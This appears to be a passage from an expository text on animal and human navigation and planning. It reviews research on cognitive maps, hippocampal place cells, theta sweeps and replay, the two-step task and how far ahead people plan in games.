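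In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's knowledge of a place is more like a flat map or a labelled graph. People walked through a virtual hedge maze containing two "wormholes", which moved them to another part of the maze and turned them round without any visible break. As a simplified example, suppose that one route puts a fountain ten metres north of the entrance, while another, through a wormhole, puts it ten metres east. No single position on a flat map fits both routes, but a labelled graph can record both because it doesn't have to give the fountain a single position.

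People learned the maze, built the wormholes into their sense of where things were, and often noticed nothing odd. When asked to walk straight to a target, they set off in directions that the wormholes had distorted. If they had been fitting everything they saw into a single consistent map, the contradictions should have caused them trouble. They seem to have had something closer to a collection of fragments, each roughly right, that did not have to fit together.

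People might cope with an impossible maze in a way they don't need elsewhere. Peer, Brunec and colleagues suggest in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* that one person may have both a cognitive map and a cognitive graph, and use whichever suits the surroundings and the task. People probably use a map in an open square with a view of the whole town, and a graph in a warren of alleys. The proposal is plausible but, like the hybrid theories of physical reasoning, it needs to predict which one a person will use.

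Either way, a labelled graph is a world model. It represents places as states and records which places a person can reach from each one, so it contains a transition function for navigation. The wormhole experiments count against people having a single accurate map of the world in their heads, but not against their having a model of it.

### What Tolman meant by a map

Tolman may never have meant "cognitive map" to refer to a literal map in the head. Delmore argues that textbooks misread his 1948 paper when they present it as the moment psychology rediscovered the mind. Tolman wrote the paper as a lecture for a general audience and barely mentioned cognitive maps in the rest of his career. In 1959 he was still calling his theoretical concepts "merely an aid to thinking". A 1949 diagram that he labelled "cognitive map" shows someone who is kept from sex by the threat of punishment and who wins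 social approval by attacking an outgroup. It contains no geography. The 1948 paper also ends with social questions, describing narrow maps as a cause of prejudice and war. Delmore concludes that the map was a device for predicting behaviour and part of an old dispute among behaviourists about whether psychology was just physiology.

The case that Tolman meant the map as a metaphor is well supported by his career but less so by the paper itself, where he wrote that something like a map of the environment "gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore takes this as loose imagery, which is possible but not the obvious reading. Delmore also thinks the lamp is a much more obvious explanation of the sunburst result than a stored map, but the replications count against this, since rats rarely went to the light. Still, John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who made the cognitive map a theory about the brain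 in the 1970s, also took Tolman's maps to be metaphors. Their theory has to be judged on its own evidence, much of which comes from place cells.

### What would settle the question

For animals, a good test would exclude all three of Bennett's explanations and avoid the shock of the sunburst maze. Cameras would record every route the animal took from its first day in the enclosure. The untried paths would always be visible behind barriers, as in Harley's maze. On the day of the test, the experimenters would carry the animal to a new starting point in a closed, slowly turning box to disrupt any running tally of its movements. They would hide the landmarks near the goal, leaving only distant ones, and put a wall across the straight line to the goal, so that remembering its distance and direction would not be enough. An animal that went the right way round on its first attempt from several starting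 points would have a comprehensive map.

For people, the crucial evidence is whether their answers fit together. Someone who knows three places can walk or point from each to the next, and on any flat map the three lines must bring them back to where they began:

$$\overrightarrow{AB} + \overrightarrow{BC} + \overrightarrow{CA} = 0$$

Nobody's answers will add up to exactly zero, because people misjudge distances and angles. If the errors are only noise, the average gap should shrink towards zero as the person gives more answers. If the gap keeps the same size and direction in an ordinary town without wormholes, the person is working from fragments never joined into one map.

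## Whether the brain plays out possible paths before a choice

A rat that reaches a junction in a maze often stops and turns its head towards one path, then the other, sometimes several times, before moving on. The psychologist Karl Muenzinger called this vicarious trial and error. *The hippocampus and exploration* recounts that Tolman thought the rat was trying out each option in its head, and that he described how the behaviour changes with learning. At first, rats choose at random and don't look back and forth. They look a great deal while their choices improve, then stop once they choose almost perfectly. This temporary increase in looking would be hard to explain if learning only strengthened connections in a switchboard. An animal with a map should consult it at that stage, when it knows something about the maze but has not yet formed a habit.

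Later observations fit this pattern. In *Corrigendum*, a correction to an earlier paper, Hasz and Redish (2018) report that rats in a maze with two choice points looked less at the first as they repeated a choice, and looked more at the second only after the maze had taken them somewhere unexpected. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people moving through a virtual world also pause longer and turn further when a choice is difficult.

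But a rat that looks down two paths may just be inspecting them. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, tested whether the looking depends on the hippocampus. They destroyed about 60 per cent of it in six rats and gave five others a sham operation. The rats then had to find which of four boxes held food, and the experimenters moved the food after every block of trials. Intact rats looked back and forth more before they had found the food than afterwards. The damaged rats showed no clear difference, and they chose less accurately. In a second task, the rats only had to learn whether food lay behind a black or a white curtain, and the damage affected neither accuracy nor looking.

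Tolman had reported the same rise and fall in looking when rats learned to tell a black curtain from a white one. So some of the behaviour he counted as evidence for maps doesn't seem to need the hippocampus. Researchers have had to record from the brain of a hesitating rat to find out whether it is considering possible paths.

### Cells for places and a theory of maps

John O'Keefe discovered place cells in 1971 while recording single neurons in the hippocampus of rats moving freely around a room. In 2005, May-Britt and Edvard Moser identified grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region that sends signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. The Nobel Assembly (2014), which awarded all three researchers a Nobel Prize, described grid cells as a coordinate system and linked the discoveries to Tolman's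 cognitive map.

O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel had turned that idea into a theory of the hippocampus in a 1978 book. As O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) summarise it, the map is a set of representations of places, connected by rules that give the distances and directions between them. The animal works out both from its own movements as it explores. Two or three landmarks in the right arrangement are enough to identify a place, so no single landmark is essential. With such a map, an animal can head for a place it cannot perceive, by any available route.

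They contrasted the map with two simpler ways of navigating, which they assigned to other parts of the brain. An animal can approach a cue, as in "go to the light", or make a fixed movement in response to one, as in "turn right at the corner". These habits strengthen or weaken gradually, whereas an animal can add a landmark to its map after one experience. An animal without a hippocampus should therefore still have its habits but be unable to learn places.

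Place cells are good evidence that the brain represents where an animal is, but weaker evidence that it has a world model, which also needs a transition function. Many place cells respond to more than the animal's current location. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, describe "splitter cells", which fire differently in the same corridor depending on whether the rat is about to turn left or right. In *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, the activity of small groups of cells in the start box and central corridor identified the route a rat was about to take. Two routes to the same destination produced different patterns. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, could predict a rat's destination and path from the cells active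 in the five seconds before it entered an arena.

This activity precedes and predicts the choice, but the rat may already have decided, in which case the cells reflect the decision rather than help make it. To show that the brain works through the options, researchers would have to find cells that represent places along possible paths firing in order before the rat sets off.

### Reading a path from spikes

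To look for such sequences, experimenters insert fine electrodes and record from dozens or hundreds of neurons at once. They first let the animal move around, and measure how often each cell fires at each position. Then they take a short stretch of the recording, count each cell's spikes, and calculate which position makes those counts most likely. If all positions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of position x given the spike counts s is

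$$P(x \mid s) \propto \left(\prod_i f_i(x)^{s_i}\right)\exp\left(-\Delta t \sum_i f_i(x)\right)$$

Here fᵢ(x) is the usual firing rate of cell i at position x, sᵢ is the number of times it fired, and Δt is the length of the stretch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cell A fires 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and once a second in the right arm, and cell B does the opposite. In a stretch of 20 milliseconds, A fires once and B is silent. The exponential term is the same for both arms, so the left arm is 20 times as likely as the right, with a probability of about 95 per cent. If the rat is still in the central corridor, its hippocampus is representing a place the rat has not reached. Repeating the calculation for successive stretches gives a path.

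The method assumes that each cell fires independently of the others and responds only to position. It always returns a position where the animal has been, whatever the cells are doing. A decoded path is therefore an interpretation of the spikes, and an unusual pattern of firing can be decoded as an ordinary walk.

### Sweeps ahead of a moving rat

While a rat moves, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls about six to twelve times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within each cycle, place cells tend to fire in order, from those for places at or just behind the rat to those for places ahead. These theta sequences, or sweeps, usually last about a tenth of a second.

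In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded hippocampal activity from rats in a maze with several T-junctions. At the junction where a mistake had the worst consequences, the position decoded from this activity moved ahead of the rat along the alternative paths while the rat looked back and forth, a behavior called vicarious trial and error. Tolman would have hoped for this result, but it didn't show that the rats used this activity to choose.

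In a narrow maze, a sweep towards a goal is hard to tell from one that simply runs the way the rat is facing. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, separated the two with recordings from the Honeycomb maze, which has 61 hexagonal platforms that can rise and sink. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring ones rise, then steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches the unmarked platform with food. The rat turns around while waiting and can seldom go straight to the food, so it often faces or moves in some other direction.

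Across 137,651 sweeps from five rats, the decoded positions tended to run towards the food whichever way the rat was moving, so they ran backwards when it was moving away from the food. After four of the rats learned a new food location, their sweeps favoured it over the old one. Neither a visible cue nor a plan to keep walking forwards explains these results, so they are good evidence that the hippocampus represents remembered places in relation to the rat.

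Yu and colleagues also compared sweeps from the last five seconds before correct and incorrect choices. Rats made more mistakes when they were far from the food, even though their sweeps were more closely aligned with it at those distances, so the researchers corrected for distance. After the correction, sweeps pointed more consistently at the food before correct choices than before incorrect ones. This result links sweeps to performance, but it rests on five rats and one-sided tests.

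The sweeps in this experiment would be an unusual kind of simulation, and they may not be simulation at all. During the wait, the rat doesn't yet know which two platforms will rise, so it cannot be comparing them. It also cannot walk straight to the food, because most of the platforms in between are down. Yu and colleagues found no relation between a sweep's direction and the rat's next movement. The sweep seems to indicate the direction of the food without showing how to get there. A rat could use this direction to pick the better platform when the two appeared, which would require a cognitive map but not playing out a path.

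### Alternating sweeps that may not be options

In 2020, Kenneth Kay and colleagues reported that as rats ran up the stem of a T-shaped maze, sweeps reached into the left arm on one theta cycle and the right arm on the next. The sweeps did not predict which arm the rat would choose, although the alternation looks as if the rat is considering each option in turn. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) offer a simpler explanation for the alternation in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*.

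Earlier recordings had shown that activity in the entorhinal cortex sweeps alternately to the left and right of an animal's path, even when the animal is wandering around an open space. Nakano and colleagues simulated straight sweeps, 20 degrees to either side, and used them to drive artificial place cells. Many of these sweeps extended beyond the maze. The decoder could return only positions in the maze, so it decoded a sweep to the left as a path up the stem and into the left arm.

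They then analysed recordings from both brain regions of a rat in an M-shaped maze. Activity in and around the entorhinal cortex led matching activity in the hippocampus by about 35 milliseconds. The alternation also appeared on the way back, when the correct turn was always the same, and even at corners with only one way to go, where the rat had no options to compare.

Nakano and colleagues found another sign that the sweeps don't follow the maze's layout. If they did, cells that represent the far corners should fire most when the rat reaches the junction. Straight sweeps would overshoot the corners by then, so the cells should fire most a little earlier. The 21 cells they tested did, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

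All these recordings come from one animal, but they weaken the case that alternating sweeps are deliberation. They do not explain Yu and colleagues' results, because a fixed alternation around the rat's path would not keep pointing at food behind the rat. In Yu and colleagues' computer model, the same network produces alternating sweeps by default and goal-directed ones when it receives a signal about the direction of the goal. On this account, the sweeps happen all the time, and the animal's goal can change their direction.

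In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, place cell sequences reached further ahead as rats learned where the reward was. The increase was about the same on correct and incorrect trials, so a sequence that reaches ahead does not guarantee a good choice.

### Replay before setting off

When a rat stops, the theta rhythm gives way to brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. During these bursts, place cells may fire in the order of a path the rat has taken, squeezing a walk of several seconds into roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Is there a pilot in the brain?*. This replay also happens in sleep, and many researchers first thought it strengthened memories.

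An experiment by Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster in 2013 suggested that replay might also be used for planning. Rats searched for food in a square arena, two metres across, with 36 small wells. The food was in the same "home" well on every other trial, and in a randomly chosen well on the trials in between. Before a rat set off for home, its replays tended to run towards the home well, including along paths the rat had not taken. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory*, which presents a computer model of the task, adds that each trip typically followed several sequences running in different directions, so the rat's brain was evidently not just rehearsing the route it was about to take.

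Yu and colleagues found 537 replays in the Honeycomb maze, and these also tended to run towards the food, although the rats had never been able to walk there directly. Replay can therefore represent paths that an animal has not taken, including paths it cannot take. Widloski and Foster (2022) reported more persuasive evidence that replay reflects what is possible. When they moved the barriers in an arena between sessions, the replayed paths soon went around the new positions. These replays seem to draw on knowledge of which places connect, the kind of knowledge a transition function contains.

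### Planning the next move or learning for later

In some experiments, what a rat replays is not related to what it does next, although it should be if replay plans the next move. Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer (2019) used a T-maze with food in one arm and water in the other, much like the Y-maze in which Spence and Lippitt had demonstrated latent learning. Hungry rats mostly chose food and thirsty rats mostly chose water, but their replays favoured the other arm. Gillespie and colleagues (2021) designed a task that encouraged replay just before a choice, but the replays did not predict the choice. They tended to represent places where the rat had previously found food and places it had not visited recently.

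If replay guides the choice, it should contain some information about which option the animal will take, even though a good planner also considers options that it rejects. These results fit better with the idea that replay keeps memories of neglected places from fading, or that it helps the animal learn something it will need later.

Dyna, a method from computer science, makes the second possibility precise. During rest, a learner uses its world model to imagine steps and updates its cached values as if it had taken them. A rat that learned this way could make updates in one pause that would take several runs under Sutton and Barto's rule. Russek and colleagues' successor learner, which repairs its table during rest, works in a similar way.

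Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw worked out which imagined steps would help such a learner most. As Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, explain, the benefit of replaying an action a in a state s is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{benefit}(s,a) = \text{Gain}(s,a) \times \text{Need}(s)$$

Gain is how much the update would improve the animal's choices in that state. Need is how often the animal can expect to visit that state, discounted as in the successor representation. Suppose one replay would improve a rat's choice at the next junction by 2 points, with a Need of 0.9, and another would improve its choice in a distant room by 10 points, with a Need of 0.1. Multiplying Gain by Need gives 1.8 for the first replay and 1 for the second, so the rat should replay the junction first.

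The formula can explain why replay often runs backwards after an animal finds food. At first, the gain is large only for the last step before the food. Once the animal has updated that step's value, the gain rises for the step before it, and so on back to the start.

Mattar and Daw assumed that the animal already knows its surroundings. Antonov and Dayan extended the theory to animals that are unsure and might do well to explore. They give the example of two slot machines. One is known to pay out 51 per cent of the time. The other is unfamiliar and should pay out about 50 per cent of the time, but could be much better or worse. For a single play, the known machine is the better choice. For two plays, suppose that every payout rate is equally likely for the unfamiliar machine. If it wins on the first play, its expected rate rises to two-thirds, and the player should stay with it. If it loses,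 the player can switch. The expected number of wins is

$$0.5 + \left(0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.51\right) \approx 1.09$$

compared with 1.02 for playing the known machine twice. Replaying the unfamiliar option can therefore be useful because of what the animal might learn from it.

These theories explain how a replay can be valuable without matching the next choice. But they face a difficulty much like the one Chen and colleagues raised about construals. An animal can't know exactly how much it will gain from a replay until it has done the replay. The formula specifies which replays would be best, but not how a brain could find them without too much computation. It is also flexible enough to fit many patterns after the fact, so its predictions about new tasks matter more than its account of old ones.

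If replay does train values, it is still evidence of a world model, because an animal can't imagine a useful step without knowing what leads to what. But it would mean that the animal does much of its thinking in advance and then acts largely out of habit.

### Evidence from people

Unlike rats, people can say what they are imagining. In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked patients with amnesia caused by hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach. Most gave fragmentary descriptions whose parts didn't fit together in space. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes how researchers came to suspect that memory, imagination and thinking about the future rely on a common system that includes the hippocampus.

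This conclusion is disputed. Larry Squire and colleagues (2010) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus could imagine future events about as well as healthy people. The results might differ because of how far the damage extends beyond the hippocampus, or how the experimenters scored the descriptions. Even the original result has more than one possible explanation, because a person who cannot remember beaches well has less material for imagining one.

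Brain recordings show more directly what happens during imagination. In *Human neural dynamics of real-world and imagined navigation*, Seeber, Stangl and colleagues (2025) studied five people who already had electrodes in their brains to treat epilepsy. The participants learned two walking routes, each with five straight segments and four turns. While they walked the routes, the theta rhythm, which in people comes in short bursts, grew stronger about a second before each turn. The rhythm rose and fell in a similar pattern when they walked on a treadmill and imagined the same routes, but not consistently when they walked on the treadmill without instructions. Seeber and colleagues could use the pattern from the real walks to estimate how far along a segment a person imagined being.

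This is a trace of the intermediate steps, but it has the same limitation as Cooper's rotation experiment, because the volunteers were told to imagine a route they knew well. They also had no decision to make.

In *Human hippocampal theta–gamma coupling coordinates sequential planning during navigation*, Huang, Bisby and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people to plan routes around a four-by-four grid of pictures while a scanner measured the magnetic fields produced by their brains. The participants learned to find a given picture in as few steps as possible. When they saw the goal at the start of a trial, theta activity in the right hippocampus was stronger the further away the goal was. This held for trials on which they then took a shortest path, and for routes made up of steps they had taken before, but Huang and colleagues found no such relation for new routes. They suggest that the signal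 mainly reflects remembering old routes.

That would count against the idea that the hippocampus works out new routes, but the evidence for a difference between new and familiar routes is weak. When Huang and colleagues compared the two directly, the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between correct and incorrect trials. Once people were moving, theta activity tracked the remaining distance on new routes too.

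Such a signal may show how long a plan is but not what it contains. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* provides more direct evidence about the content. People followed sequences of animal pictures, some of which started alike while others ended alike. Activity in the hippocampus at different moments was more similar between sequences that would end alike, so it seems to have carried information about the pictures still to come.

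### Interfering with the sequences

None of these recordings can show that the sequences cause anything. One way to test whether they do is to disable the hippocampus. In Bett and colleagues' study, rats with hippocampal damage made more mistakes both before and after they had found the food, so the hippocampus mattered for the task. But damage removes everything the hippocampus does, including remembering where the food was. Some kinds of flexible navigation also survive without the hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals whose hippocampus was not working could still follow new paths to a goal that stayed in one place.

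Nakano and colleagues discuss two studies that interfered for shorter periods with the medial septum, which helps drive the theta rhythm. Quirk and colleagues found that disruption during the return journey impaired performance, but disruption in the central corridor, just before the choice, did not. Zhang and colleagues also found that stimulation in the central corridor made no difference, while stimulation in the area where the animal waited between trials reduced both the number of ripples and the accuracy of its choices. If animals used theta sweeps to choose, disruption just before the choice should have done the most harm. These results suggest instead that theta matters for storing what has happened and that ripples help the animal use that memory.

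Jadhav and colleagues (2012) used a brief electrical pulse to cut short each ripple that began while a rat was awake on a W-shaped track. The rats became worse at choosing the correct outer arm, which required remembering where they had just been, but could still return to the centre. Ripples during waking hours therefore contribute to good choices. Because the pulses cut off ripples regardless of the path they contained, the experiment does not show whether the rats lost a plan or a memory.

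In a more recent experiment, Lai and colleagues (2023) decoded rats' place cells as they fired and used the result to move the rat, or an object, around a virtual arena. The rats learned to steer to a goal by activating the cells for that place while they were somewhere else. So a rat can bring a distant place to mind, in at least this limited sense, when it has a reason to. The experiment doesn't show whether rats do this before ordinary choices.

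### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would interrupt sequences according to their content. A computer would decode each sweep or replay as it began and cut short only those heading for the left arm. On other days, as a control, it would interrupt the same number regardless of content. If rats use the sequences to plan, interrupting the left-arm ones should change the next choice. If the sequences train values or preserve memories, the next choice should stay the same, but the rat should do worse later, when it needs what it would have learned about the left arm.

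Experimenters also need to find out whether theta sweeps represent paths or only directions. They could test this by putting a wall between a rat and its food and letting the rat learn the way around. The sweeps should bend around the end of the wall if they represent possible paths, but go straight through it if they represent only the direction of the food.

Nakano and colleagues propose using an F-shaped maze, in which both arms branch off to the right of the central corridor, to test whether sweeps follow the available options or a built-in rhythm of alternating between right and left. If the sweeps still alternate between the two arms, the rhythm alone cannot explain the alternation. If they alternate between right and left, even though there is no arm on the left, and the rats choose as well as they do in a T-maze, the alternation probably has little to do with making the choice.

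## How far ahead people look when they plan

Recordings from the hippocampus show some of the places an animal represents before it moves, but not how many steps ahead it plans. Researchers have mostly tried to infer how far ahead people plan from their choices in games and puzzles. They first had to find out whether ordinary players use a model of the game at all. Much of the evidence on that question comes from one small gambling task.

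### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced the two-step task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. In their version, the player first chooses between A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen the rest of the time, and B reverses those odds. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the one the player picks either pays out or doesn't.

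After a win on the less usual screen, a simple model-free learner tends to repeat its first choice and a model-based player tends to switch. The model-based player does so because it works out the value of each first choice from the screens it leads to:

$$Q(A) = 0.7\,V_{\text{pink}} + 0.3\,V_{\text{blue}} \qquad Q(B) = 0.3\,V_{\text{pink}} + 0.7\,V_{\text{blue}}$$

V is the value of the better symbol on a screen. If a player picks A, wins on the blue screen and raises that screen's value by 0.2, A gains 0.06 and B gains 0.14, so B now looks better than it did compared with A. The two strategies therefore disagree after every rare transition:

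| Last trial | Model-free player tends to | Model-based player tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Seventeen people played about 200 trials each, and as a group they showed both patterns. They repeated a first choice more often after a win, but the size of this effect depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen. Daw and colleagues then fitted a learner that calculates both kinds of value and chooses by their weighted average. The median player gave 61 per cent of the weight to the model-free values and 39 per cent to the model-based values.

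Daw and colleagues scanned the players' brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region closely associated with dopamine, reflected both model-free and model-based values, although the researchers had expected it to follow the prediction errors of a purely model-free learner. The model-based part was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. This makes it harder to argue that the brain has a separate habit system that doesn't use the structure of the task.

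### Clearer instructions

The figure of 61 per cent may reflect the instructions more than habit. Other researchers later explained the task through a story about magic carpets that covered all its elements and transitions. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, which used the same approach and added a seven-question quiz, reports that people given this story relied mainly on model-based learning. *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* (Wise, Emery and Radulescu, 2024) also reports that people's choices are more model-based after story-like instructions than after abstract ones.

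The likely explanation is that many players who seemed to act from habit had misunderstood the task and were planning with the wrong model. For instance, someone who believes A is having a lucky spell will pick it again after a win on either screen. The standard analysis counts this choice as model-free, even though it comes from a model. Akam and colleagues had found the opposite error, in which learners that never plan look model-based, so the mixture that Daw and colleagues measured could overstate or understate how much people plan.

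Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* confirm that the original task gives people little reason to plan. The task also cannot show how far ahead people look, because it requires only two steps of thinking and a player can consider every possibility (*Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*).

### Changing the rewards or the passages

A one-off change avoids some of these problems. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave people a test much like the rat's maze with two doors, in which either the rewards or the passages change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design. Participants saw two sequences of three items, each sequence ending in a different reward. They then saw only the last two items of each sequence, with one change. In one condition, the rewards had swapped. In the other, the final items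 had swapped but kept their old rewards, so the second item in each sequence now led to a different final item. Finally, participants said which starting item they preferred, although they had not seen either since the change.

A score of 0 meant that a person's preference had not changed, and a score of 1 meant that it had completely reversed. As in the rat's maze, people who rely on cached values should score 0 whether the rewards or the passages change, and people who use a full transition function should score 1 in both cases. People who use a successor representation that isn't updated during rest should score 1 only when the rewards change. The 58 participants averaged 0.52 when the rewards changed and 0.45 when the passages changed, a small but reliable difference.

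Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with planning from a full model. If the scores simply add up, planning accounts for roughly the 0.45, since only planning helps when a passage changes, and the successor representation accounts for the extra 0.07. So the experiment is better evidence that people know the individual steps than that they store a table of destinations. In both conditions, the score was only about half that of a full reversal.

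*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* offers another explanation, in which people have no such table and remember only single experiences. Its program stores each item with a fading trace of the items that came before. To judge a starting item, it retrieves what came next, uses that to retrieve what came after, and adds up the remembered rewards. Its preferences never fully reverse because it sometimes retrieves an outdated memory. After a passage changes, the traces of the original sequence bias it towards the old ending. The program scored 0.52 for changed rewards and 0.34 for changed passages. People also score higher for changed rewards, but the program does worse than they do on changed passages. It still looks ahead one step at a time.

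### Measuring depth in games

Measuring how many steps ahead people plan requires a task in which looking further ahead keeps improving the result. Researchers have traditionally used chess. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, report that classical studies found an average depth of between 3.6 and 5.4 moves for top players, while another study found an average of 13.8 for grandmasters. Such disagreement is not surprising, because chess is too complicated for precise estimates of depth.

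van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a moment to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions.

Their model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth, and adding up their weights. It then uses best-first search, always exploring further along the line of play that currently looks best. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) gives an example in which Black is considering two moves, which lead to positions worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first move further and finds a reply by White that cuts its value to 0.3. Since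 White will presumably play that reply, the model turns to the move worth 1.8.

To make human-like mistakes, the model adds noise to its scores, overlooks some patterns at random, and discards moves that look bad without exploring them. Researchers infer how deeply a person searches by adjusting the model's settings until its moves best match that person's, then measuring how deeply the model searches. By this measure, van Opheusden and colleagues found that players search deeper as they gain expertise.

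Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the finding in a long argument over whether experts mostly search further ahead or mostly recognise patterns. The two are hard to separate by fitting a model. In four-in-a-row, a line of three with both ends open usually wins, because the opponent can block only one end. A player can work this out by looking ahead to the block and the winning reply, or can already know the pattern and see it at once. If the model's list of patterns omits something that experts recognise, the fitted model may explain their moves with extra search depth instead.

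### Judging a game before playing it

Expert play shows what people can do after practice, but Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied how people reason about a game before they have played it. They made 121 games by varying the board, the number of pieces needed in a row and the rules. In some games, diagonal lines didn't count. In others, one player placed two pieces on the opening turn, or the first to complete a line lost. Apart from noughts and crosses, almost all the games were new to the participants.

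In the main experiment, 238 people read the rules of about ten games each and looked at an empty board. They estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw and, if it didn't, how likely the first player was to win. Collins and colleagues combined the answers into an expected payoff for the first player:

$$\text{payoff} = P(\text{no draw}) \times \left[P(\text{win} \mid \text{no draw}) - P(\text{loss} \mid \text{no draw})\right]$$

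A fair game scores 0, and one that the first player always wins scores 1.

Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, imagines a few complete games between two players who think only one step ahead. At each turn, the player gives every legal move a score:

$$\text{score} = 2^{n_1} + 2^{n_2} + 2^{1-\xi}$$

Here n₁ is the length of the line the move would make, provided that line could still grow into a winning one. If the move wins, n₁ is increased by one. The second number, n₂, is the length of the line the opponent would have made by playing there, minus a half unless that line would have won. The last term favours squares near the centre, and ξ is the square's distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1. When four in a row wins, completing a line adds 32 to a move's score, blocking the opponent's winning move adds 16, making a line of three adds 8, and stopping the opponent from making one adds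 about 5.7. The player usually picks a move with a high score, and a move that scores 2.3 points more than another is about ten times as likely to be picked.

To evaluate a game, the model plays it through six times in this way and averages the results. If the first player wins four of the simulated games, loses one and draws one, the payoff is (4 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5. Collins and colleagues chose six because, with five to seven games, the model's answers differed from one another about as much as people's did. Battaglia and colleagues used similar reasoning to estimate that people run three to seven mental simulations of a block tower falling.

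Collins and colleagues compared the Intuitive Gamer with models that compute more, compute less or never vary their choice. The table shows the share of the variation in people's payoff judgments that each model explained.

| How the imagined players choose moves | R² |
|---|---|
| One step ahead, with some randomness | 0.81 |
| Search about five moves deep | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out thousands of continuations | 0.60 |
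| One step ahead, always taking the top-scoring move | 0.53 |
| Random moves | 0.47 |

No model could have achieved an R² much above 0.81, because one half of the participants predicted the other half's judgments with an R² of 0.82. The result for random moves shows that the rules alone explain almost half of the variation in judgments. Models that search deeper play better but match people less well, because people judge a game by how ordinary beginners would play it. For 78 of the games, Collins and colleagues could estimate the result of perfect play, but these estimates explained only 62 per cent of the variation in people's judgments.

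Another 246 people rated how much fun the games would be. Their ratings depended on how balanced the imagined games were, how long they lasted and how often a thinking player beat one who moved at random. These three measures explained 57 per cent of the variation in ratings, out of a possible 60, and predicted the ratings better than surface features such as the size of the board. This pattern would be harder to explain if people judged the games from their descriptions alone.

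The imagined players look one step ahead when they choose each move, but the model follows a single line of play to the end of the game, so in one sense it looks very far ahead. It's hard to believe that people do this in full, because six imagined games on a ten-by-ten board could take up to 600 moves, and the whole session of about 11 games lasted around 25 minutes. Collins and colleagues also tried a version that could stop an imagined game early and call it a draw. It fitted about as well, with closer to four imagined games, so we can't tell from the data how far people's simulations go. Participants could also try out moves on an on-screen board, so some of the simulation may not have been mental.

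### Playing for the first time

Even if people think only one step ahead when they imagine a new game, they might think harder when they play it. Collins and colleagues had 302 people play one another for small bonuses, with one round of each game. Over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer assigned the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the five-move searcher did, and about twice the probability that random play did. It was the best of the three models for 37 of the 41 games.

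The model did less well on noughts and crosses, which people already know, and on games in which completing a line loses. It also lost much of its advantage over deeper versions late in a game, when few squares are empty and looking further ahead takes less effort. Together with the results from four-in-a-row, this suggests that how far ahead people look depends on practice and on how much there is to consider, rather than being a fixed limit.

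The comparison with deep search does not isolate the effect of depth, because the five-move searcher also adds up scores over the whole board, whereas the Intuitive Gamer scores only the move in question. Collins and colleagues gave both models the same settings for weights and randomness and did not check whether the searcher plays like a human expert. They did find that the Intuitive Gamer matched people's payoff judgments less well when it searched deeper, which is better evidence about depth.

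### Adjusting depth to the problem

Eluchans and colleagues directly tested whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. On a phone, players traced a path through a grid to collect every gem within 60 seconds, without crossing the same point twice. They could solve the easiest problems by always going to the nearest gem. In others, this led to a dead end, and players had to plan a path through up to eight gems before setting off.

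The researchers wrote eight planners, one for each value of n from 1 to 8. Each finds the shortest path through the next n gems, follows it and plans again. The researchers compared these planners with what each person did before first turning back. For problems that required planning five gems ahead, the five-gem planner was most often the best match, and the same pattern held for the other seven depths.

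Part of this result follows from people's success, since someone who solves a five-gem problem without turning back cannot resemble a planner that gets stuck on it. The more interesting finding is that people did not look like deep planners on easy problems. But when Eluchans and colleagues added random errors to the planners, which improved the fit, they could no longer distinguish a player who adapts from one who always plans eight gems ahead. The analysis also covers only the 65 of 160 people who attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems, and they may have been unusually keen planners.

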